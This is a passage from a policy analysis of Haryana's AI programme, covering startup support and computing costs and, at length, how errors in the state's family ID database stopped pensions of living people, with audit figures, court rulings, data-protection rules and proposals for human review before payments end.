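Haryana's plan differs from both versions in Chile. Official accounts describe mentoring and access to shared computers but don't mention a cash grant for each company, although the pillar's name includes "financing". Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee didn't test mentoring without cash, and founders who are short of money may benefit little from advice alone. Grants on the Chilean scale for 100 companies would cost about Rs 36 crore, less than 8% of the programme's outlay, so the state could probably afford to offer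 both grants and mentoring.

Office space deserves less priority. In Elets eGov, Aparajita lists incubation centres in all the industrial estates of HSIIDC, the state's industrial development corporation, among the measures that support the AI plan. The Chilean results suggest that the state should first find a few dozen experienced founders who will meet young companies every month and ask them hard questions.

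### Why the number of startups is a weak target

Haryana should have little trouble finding 100 startups. According to PIB, India has around 1.8 lakh startups, and nearly 89% of those launched in the previous year used AI in their products or services. The state could fill its quota with Gurugram companies that were already doing well and report success within months. Both the state programme and the national AI centres of excellence might also count some of the same companies, because the national government expects its centres to incubate startups too.

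Survival is a better measure, but only when set against a comparison group. Suppose 60 of Haryana's 100 startups are still in business after three years. If 55 of 100 similar applicants that narrowly missed a place also survive, the programme may have saved about five companies. If 65 survive, it may have done nothing useful, or even harmed some companies by keeping founders busy with events. The state would need to keep the applications of companies it rejects and track those companies as carefully as the ones it accepts.

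Even this comparison would be rough. With 100 companies in each group, chance alone could easily move the difference by 14 percentage points either way, so a five-point gap would be weak evidence of an effect. Haryana could combine several years' results or pool data with other Indian states that run similar schemes. It could also ask more detailed questions, such as whether a company has a paying customer other than the government.

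One success can also distort average revenue. If 99 startups each earn Rs 20 lakh a year and one earns Rs 50 crore, the average is about Rs 70 lakh, more than three times what a typical company earns. The state should therefore publish median revenue as well as the total. A single big success can still justify a startup scheme's cost, but officials would have to show that the company needed their help.

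### What a state computing facility would add

AI startups need computers as well as advice. At the IndiaAI Mission's price of Rs 65 per GPU-hour, a startup that uses eight GPUs for 200 hours a month would pay Rs 1.04 lakh a month. For 100 such startups, this would cost about Rs 12.5 crore a year. Haryana could cover a year's cost with less than 3% of the programme's outlay, without building any computing facilities.

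Owning chips makes sense only if people use them most of the time. If a chip and its share of the server cost Rs 25 lakh, the same money would rent a national GPU continuously for more than four years. If startups used the chip only 30% of the time, they could rent the same hours for nearly 15 years before spending Rs 25 lakh, and the chip would be obsolete long before then. Electricity, cooling and technicians would add to the cost of ownership.

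This calculation uses the low national price but doesn't account for how long startups wait for a GPU. If Haryana's companies regularly wait for months, a local facility would be worth more than estimated here. The national subsidy might also shrink when the mission's five years end in 2029. The state could prepare for both problems by reserving capacity from a commercial provider that it could give up later if demand was low.

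The national mission also provides data through AIKosh, a platform that had more than 3,000 datasets and 243 AI models by July 2025. Haryana could add its less sensitive data there, and companies could use it on rented chips.

The best reason for a state facility is to handle data that shouldn't leave the government's control, such as household records and medical scans. Testing an existing AI tool on such records takes far fewer chips than training a large new model, but it requires secure storage and staff to check who has opened which file. A small, secure system in Panchkula could do this, and startups with ordinary data could rent computing elsewhere.

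## Case reports and audits: Haryana's family ID and the rules for AI in government

Family ID records are the household records that most need a secure system in Panchkula. Saini wants the AI data centre there to match its data through the family ID, so mistakes in the family ID database could spread to any AI tool that uses the centre's records. Haryana has already stopped tens of thousands of pensions because of family ID data and had to restart most of them.

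### How the family ID works

Each family gets an eight-digit number. By May 2026 the state had registered 77.4 lakh families with 2.98 crore members, or nearly everyone in Haryana, according to Punjab Kesari's *Complete income verification through Gram Sabhas, says Haryana CM* (2026). Manohar Lal Khattar, Saini's predecessor, launched the system in July 2019 and made it compulsory for welfare benefits a year later. *Parivar Pehchan Patra Yojna, Haryana*, on the national government's services portal, describes the data as "provided with the consent of the family", though a family that needs a pension or cheap grain can hardly refuse.

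An adult in the family signs a declaration, and the state then checks each item separately. It uses Aadhaar numbers to find the same people in other databases, including land records, tax returns, electricity bills and the government payroll. If these records don't establish a family's income, a local committee makes enquiries. If that fails, the state estimates the income using a method that it describes in its documents as "logic-based artificial intelligence" but hasn't published.

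The family ID system records a death when a relative uploads a death certificate or when it takes the death from the civil register. Whoever reports a death to the register has to enter the dead person's Aadhaar number. Haryana Vidhan Sabha's *Response to Calling Attention Motion No. 23* (2023), a government reply published by the state assembly, admits that some people entered their own number by mistake, so the system marked them as dead. A simple check could catch many of these errors by comparing the name and age on the death record with those attached to the Aadhaar number.

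Haryana Vidhan Sabha's *The Number of discontinued Old-Age Pensions* (2023) describes the procedure for old-age pensions, which dates from June 2022. On the first day of each month, the system looks for people who are about to turn 60, or who are older and have no pension. It sends unverified ages and incomes to a local committee. The welfare department then asks those who qualify whether they want the pension and starts paying those who do.

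On the same day, the system checks the incomes of existing pensioners. If a pensioner and spouse together have a verified income above the limit, which was Rs 2 lakh a year at the time, the department marks the pensioner as inactive and stops payment. The procedure includes a text message when a pension restarts, but no message, call or visit before it stops.

The law makes such a decision hard to question. Under the Haryana Parivar Pehchan Act of 2021, the state may accept verified family ID data as "conclusive proof" of eligibility. A July 2022 notification exempted the welfare department from rechecking the age, income or residence data when granting a pension, though it could report a mistake it noticed.

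Subsidised rations depend on the same income figure. The state removes families with incomes above Rs 1.8 lakh a year from its below-poverty-line list, and a high electricity bill can also exclude a household. Families can see online why they were excluded and ask the electricity company to check the bill.

Most of this is ordinary database matching, and only the last-resort income estimate is described as AI. The pension errors are therefore weak evidence about modern AI models, but much better evidence about the records such models would use in Haryana and how the state responds to computer errors about individuals.

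### Living people recorded as dead

Tapasya, Sambhav and Joshi investigated the errors for Al Jazeera and The Reporters' Collective, a group of Indian investigative journalists. The Pulitzer Center, an American charity that funds journalism, supported the work and republished the article. Tapasya travelled to Haryana to meet families who had lost benefits. The team also studied the few public documents on the system. It filed right-to-information requests about the system's design and asked the Chief Minister's office for the AI's logic, formula and source code, but the state didn't answer.

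The best-known case in Pulitzer Center's *In India, an Algorithm Declares Them Dead* (2024) is Dhuli Chand, a 102-year-old from Rohtak district whose pension stopped in early 2022 because the family ID listed him as dead. His grandson said the family visited district offices at least ten times, five of them with Chand. In September, Chand dressed as a bridegroom and rode a chariot through Rohtak behind a band, with a placard saying in the local dialect that he was alive. He met a local politician, and officials then released his pension.

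Ram Chander and his wife Ompati, both 60, lost their pensions in March 2022, six months after the payments began. He filed complaints and swore an affidavit that they were both alive. In July, officials corrected the family ID, but another government database still listed the couple as dead. The couple had to appear in person at the district office before their pensions resumed, about six months after the payments stopped.

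This case matters for the data exchange that Saini wants to build. When departments keep copies of each other's records, a correction to the original has to reach every department that holds a copy, and each one has to reverse anything it did because of the error.

Daya Kor, a 64-year-old widow, lost her pension because her family ID listed her and her nine-year-old granddaughter as each earning Rs 6 lakh a year. Her son, a school bus driver who also farms part-time, was the family's only earner and made about Rs 7,000 a month from driving. He said officials would not correct the family ID without an income certificate, or issue the certificate without a family ID. Kor eventually got her pension back. A rule requiring a person to review any six-figure income recorded for a child would have caught the mistake before she lost any payments.

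The investigators couldn't tell whether these errors came from typing mistakes, bad matches or the AI estimate, because the state wouldn't explain. They blame "an algorithm" in their headline. That is fair for the decision to stop payments, but the false entry may have come from something else.

Other reports make it very unlikely that the journalists found only a few isolated cases. In September 2022, The Tribune reported that government records listed many living pensioners as dead and many widows' husbands as alive. Khattar personally gave Rs 2,500 to a woman whose pension had stopped and promised that such pensioners would get their money back by the next month.

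The errors continued. In October 2025, The Tribune reported that Mahavir Singh, a 73-year-old in Fatehabad whose wife had died the year before, had stopped receiving his pension. An official said the family ID didn't have his updated Aadhaar details. In September 2026, Punjab Kesari reported that pension records listed Surjan Singh, 80, as having died on 26 March 2025, though he was alive and living with his wife in Faridabad.

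These cases show that the failure happens, that it can last for months and that the state hadn't eliminated it by late 2026. They can't show how common it is, because journalists look for people with a grievance and would find much the same cases whether the database was wrong about 500 pensioners or 50,000. Journalists also miss people who gave up, or who died before anyone corrected the record.

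### How many pensions stopped by mistake

The government's replies to the assembly give a better idea of the frequency. Haryana Vidhan Sabha's *Survey of Eligible Families* (2023) covers all types of pension up to 18 February 2023, while the reply of 29 August 2023 covers only old-age pensions.

| Pensions stopped on family ID data | Stopped | Restored | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds, to February 2023 | 1,04,655 | 67,614 | 65% |
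| Of these, Yamunanagar district | 37,988 | 34,347 | 90% |
| Of these, the other 21 districts | 66,667 | 33,267 | 50% |
| Old-age pensions only, to August 2023 | 63,353 | 44,050 | 70% |

Yamunanagar accounts for more than a third of the stopped pensions. The state stopped 35,535 there in the 2022-23 financial year and soon restored 32,741 of them. No other district had more than 2,144 stopped that year. This looks like one large mistake, such as a bad file, but the reply contains no explanation.

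The 50% for the other districts probably understates the error rate, because the state hadn't finished checking. It had restored 61% of the pensions it stopped there in 2021-22 but only 20% of those it stopped in 2022-23. The better figure is from August, by which time seven in ten of the halted old-age pensions had turned out to belong to people who qualified.

About 17.5 lakh people received the old-age pension in April 2022, so the 44,050 restored pensions equal about one in 40 recipients. This is only a rough estimate, because some families may have entered a wrong income themselves and later corrected it, and some eligible people may never have complained. The government attributed all 63,353 halts to data that families had declared themselves. That may explain some of the income errors, but it probably doesn't explain why Dhuli Chand was recorded as dead.

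The halts also caught real errors. Of the 19,303 old-age pensions that remained stopped, 17,661 belonged to people whose deaths the state had confirmed in the official register. At Rs 2,750 a month, the rate the investigators gave, stopping all 63,353 pensions saved about Rs 5.3 crore a month in improper payments but also withheld about Rs 12.1 crore a month from people entitled to the money.

In March 2023, the state was withholding 22,198 old-age pensions, 9,006 of them over income and 10,637 because of a reported death. Only 477 of the death reports came from the official register. Another 7,591 came from young people working under a state employment scheme, and the rest came from the family ID. The state seems to have checked most of these reports against the register only after it had stopped paying.

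The family ID probably listed thousands of living people as dead. Between July 2021 and August 2023, the state received 7,583 requests to mark someone as alive, and it had settled all but 160. Some requests may have been false or duplicates, and not all concerned pensioners.

Pulitzer Center also reports that the state stopped the pensions of 2,77,115 elderly people over three years because they were "dead", and that several thousand of them were alive. The total counts recorded deaths, and most of those people really had died. Haryana Vidhan Sabha's December 2023 reply, *Number Pension Beneficiaries*, lists 71,873 deaths among old-age pensioners in 2022. That is about 4% of recipients, a normal death rate for people over 60.

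The figure of 2,77,115 may include cases other than deaths. In March 2022, Geetanjali Gayatri reported in The Tribune that the state had ended almost the same number of old-age pensions, 2.77 lakh, for all reasons since 2019, and that about 90% of those pensioners had died.

The December 2023 reply must leave out most temporary halts. It lists only 5,647 old-age, widow and disability pensions that stopped in 2022 for reasons other than death, although the state had halted over a lakh of pensions on family ID data by the following February. A pensioner whose payments stopped for six months and then resumed would probably not appear in the reply.

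Saini relied on the same distinction in 2026, when opposition parties accused the state of cancelling pensions. Rediff's *Haryana CM Saini Denies Opposition's Pension Cancellation Claims* (2026) reports that he told the assembly officials had found discrepancies in about 1.30 lakh cases and were checking them, but had not "discontinued" the pensions. IANS's *Haryana CM Denies Pension Cuts, Vows Financial Security for Elderly* (2026) reports that three days earlier he had said the state might pause payments while it checked. Someone who buys food with the Rs 3,200 a month has to go without that money during a pause, as they would after a cancellation. Saini didn't say how many pensions were paused.

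### Courts, audits and corrections

The courts have limited how the state uses the family ID but haven't struck it down. By August 2023, the Punjab and Haryana High Court had dismissed two challenges to it. In 2025 the court ordered the state to make sure nobody went without essential services, such as drinking water, health care or the police, for lack of a family ID. This account of the order comes from The Tribune's *Don't deny essential services due to lack of PPP, says Kumari Selja*, which reports a statement by Selja, an opposition member of parliament who wants the state to make the family ID voluntary. (PPP is short for the family ID's Hindi name.) The services she listed don't include pensions, so the order may not help someone like Daya Kor.

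Going to court is also slow for a single household, and few pensioners would hire a lawyer over Rs 2,750 a month. In the Punjab and Haryana High Court case *Kashi Ram versus State of Haryana and others* (2024), a man asked the court to order the state to add a member of his family to the database. He filed in 2023, and the judge decided the case on 30 April 2024.

There seems to be no published independent audit of the family ID's accuracy. The closest substitute is the state's own rechecking, which covered only people whose benefits had already stopped. A proper audit would also visit a random sample of families whose records nobody had questioned. If auditors checked 1,000 pensioners and found serious errors in 30 of the records, the true error rate would probably be between 2% and 4%. The same visits would also find people who receive a pension wrongly.

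The number of correction requests suggests that errors of some kind are very common. By August 2023, the state had received nearly 53 lakh correction requests and just over 10 lakh complaints about benefits and services. It had resolved 88% of the requests and 96% of the complaints, though "resolved" can include refusals. Many of the correction requests were trivial, including 11.56 lakh that only changed a mobile number.

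Haryana was still changing the checks in 2026. In May, J. Ganesan told Saini that many families couldn't get benefits because the state hadn't verified their income, and that local committees often sent in conflicting figures. Saini told officials to put the figures before the gram sabha, the assembly of a village's adult residents, and to treat its decision as final.

Neighbours may well know who owns a tractor or has a son working in Canada. But a public meeting is a poor place to make a decision that cannot be appealed, because it exposes private finances and gives a powerful family the chance to punish an enemy. Gurugram and Faridabad also need another method, because cities have no gram sabhas.

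Many older people have no proof of age either. By July, according to Khabar Fast's *हरियाणा के पेंशन लाभार्थियों को खुशकबरी* (2026), the state had sent pensioners messages asking them to verify their date of birth within 30 days. It accepted five kinds of document and was considering whether to also accept that a person was over 60 if their eldest child was at least 42. Someone who had their first child at 18 would pass this test at 60, but someone who had their first at 28 would have to wait until 70. Before the family ID, the rules set the child's age at 40 and required childless applicants without papers to see two doctors.

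The July report also includes the most important correction so far, the government's promise to keep paying pensions until it had finished the age check. In November, the state gave senior local officers the final check on dates of birth, according to Punjab Kesari. This should prevent some careless decisions, but it could also create a backlog, since these officers have many other duties.

### The government's case for the family ID

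The government argues that the family ID finds people who qualify for help and spares them the paperwork. By late August 2023, 1,03,828 people had started receiving an old-age pension this way. The number of ration cards for poor households in the state rose from 27 lakh in January 2022 to 36.6 lakh by August 2023. Students and job applicants could print caste certificates at home, whereas four officials previously had to handle each application.

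These benefits are large enough that it is hard to describe the system as mainly a way to cut welfare. Under the old system, a widow who couldn't read might never have applied for a pension.

Saini told the assembly in 2026 that over 20 lakh elderly people were receiving pensions, and asked how the number could have grown if the state had been cutting pensions. The growth shows that the scheme was expanding, but the total could rise even though some people lost their pensions by mistake, because new pensioners can easily outnumber them.

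Officials also defend the family ID as a way to stop fraud. Saini described a 2011 check in 16 districts, where 15.98 lakh people were on the pension rolls but only 11.44 lakh bank accounts were opened for the payments. He took this as a sign of nearly 5 lakh fake claims. The gap was about 4.5 lakh, and some of those people may have been real villagers who found it hard to open an account. Bank transfers exposed any fake claims eight years before the family ID existed.

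The family ID seems to save money. Pensions for the 17,661 dead people would have cost about Rs 58 crore a year, more than the Rs 47.8 crore the state spent on the whole family ID system in 2022-23. But the state had been checking pensioners against the death register since at least 2019, so it might have caught many of them without the family ID.

The state might keep these benefits with fewer errors if officials checked with people before stopping a pension, as they already do before starting one. By August 2023, 18,871 people, about 10% of those the system had proposed, had declined a new pension because the data about them was wrong. Asking them first caught these mistakes before they caused any harm.

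In August 2026, Saini told the World Bank that Haryana would build a second, more modern and user-friendly version of the family ID, and that several other states were studying the system, The Pioneer reported. That month Delhi, which was planning its own family ID, was reconsidering parts of Haryana's model. Officials feared that the way it records families could complicate inheritance, particularly for married women, according to Hindustan Times' *Delhi reconsidering Haryana model for Parivar Pehchan ID* (2026). A more user-friendly website would not help with that problem or with false death records.

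### Which rules bind the state

India has no general law on AI. The national IT ministry published the India AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025, but they are advisory, so a pensioner can't sue Haryana for ignoring them. The guidelines set out seven principles, including fairness, accountability and putting people first. They also recommend that organisations give people a way to report harm from AI and have it resolved within a reasonable time.

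The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 binds the state. The government issued the detailed rules in November 2025 and gave organisations 18 months before most duties begin, so under that timetable those duties apply from May 2027. If the AI programme starts using household records before then, the main protections will not yet be in force.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it would mean for a pensioner |
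|---|---|---|
| Haryana Parivar Pehchan Act, 2021 | Binding | The state may treat verified data as conclusive |
| Data protection act and 2025 rules | Binding, with most duties due from May 2027 | Data used for decisions must be accurate, and people can complain |
| India AI Governance Guidelines, 2025 | Advisory | Good practice, but no enforceable right |
| Haryana data exchange policy | Promised, with no published text reported | Unknown |

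The act's most useful clause for pensioners requires an organisation to make sure a person's data is complete, accurate and consistent if it is likely to use the data to make a decision about them. The 2025 rules set a weaker standard of "reasonable efforts" when a government handles data to provide benefits. They also require the government to tell people that it is using their data and whom to contact.

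The act gives governments several exemptions. They can use data for benefits without asking for new consent if the person agreed earlier or if the data comes from an official register that the national government has approved for this. They needn't erase data when someone asks. They also needn't correct it on request if they don't use it for decisions that affect the person, but this exemption wouldn't cover errors in pension records. The national government can exempt whole agencies for reasons such as security and public order, though such an exemption would be hard to justify for a welfare department. Research and statistics are exempt too, provided nobody uses the results to make a decision about an individual.

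The research exemption could cover an analyst who uses Saini's data lake to count the elderly people in each district. It would no longer apply if the welfare department then used the same records to choose which pensions to stop. Haryana would need to keep these uses apart and record who opened which file and why.

Even when fully in force, the act will give pensioners limited help. It includes no right to an explanation of an automated decision or to a human review. Organisations will have up to 90 days to deal with a complaint, after which the person can go to the national Data Protection Board. The Board can impose large fines, but it can't award compensation or grant a pension.

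Older Indian law may offer more protection. The courts have long held that officials should normally give people notice and a hearing before taking away something they depend on. That principle applies whether a clerk or a computer makes the decision, but someone has to go to court to enforce it.

Haryana's data exchange policy could put these principles into practice, for example by requiring departments to pass on corrections within a week. 5 Dariya News reported in June 2026 that the state would introduce the policy "soon". In August, Saini still spoke of developing it.

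### The ethical governance pillar and a stopped pension

The programme's fifth pillar would have to deal with cases like those of 2022, for example, if an AI tool in the new data centre classified a widow in Sirsa as dead or as earning too much.

First, she would need to know about it before the money stops. The official accounts of the programme don't mention a duty to notify her. The state's 2026 messages about birth dates show that it can send warnings, but a text message isn't enough by itself. The 11.56 lakh requests to change a mobile number suggest that many numbers in the database were out of date. The family ID website also sends login codes to the head of the family, who may be a son living in another city. A letter or a visit would be safer for an 80-year-old.

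She would also need someone to appeal to. People can complain online about the family ID, and a district official checks in person when someone is wrongly recorded as dead. But the office that handles the appeal also runs the family ID in the district, so it is judging its own records. The state has not announced a separate appeals body for the AI programme.

The same problem exists at the top, where Ganesan runs ARJUN, Hartron and the Citizen Resources Information Department, which owns the family ID. He may do all three jobs well, but an ethics unit that reports to him would have to criticise its own chief's database. The unit would be more independent if it reported to the assembly, or to a retired judge with the power to restart a payment.

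Finally, somebody would have to check the data before the state acted on it. In June, Saini promised that the centre would hold "transparent and accurate data", but the accounts of the programme don't specify who would test its accuracy, or how. The pillar might well include such checks, but so far only its name is public.

The checks wouldn't need advanced technology or much money. In 2023 Haryana had 19,825 local committees to verify family data. If they had visited all 63,353 old-age pensioners before the state stopped their pensions, each committee would have made about three visits. Paying everyone for two more months while the committees worked would have cost about Rs 10.6 crore in pensions for people who turned out not to qualify, and the state could have recovered some of that from dead pensioners' bank accounts.

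The World Bank could give the state a reason to do this by making human review one of the results that release its loan. Before a payment ends, a person would have to check any AI recommendation to stop it.
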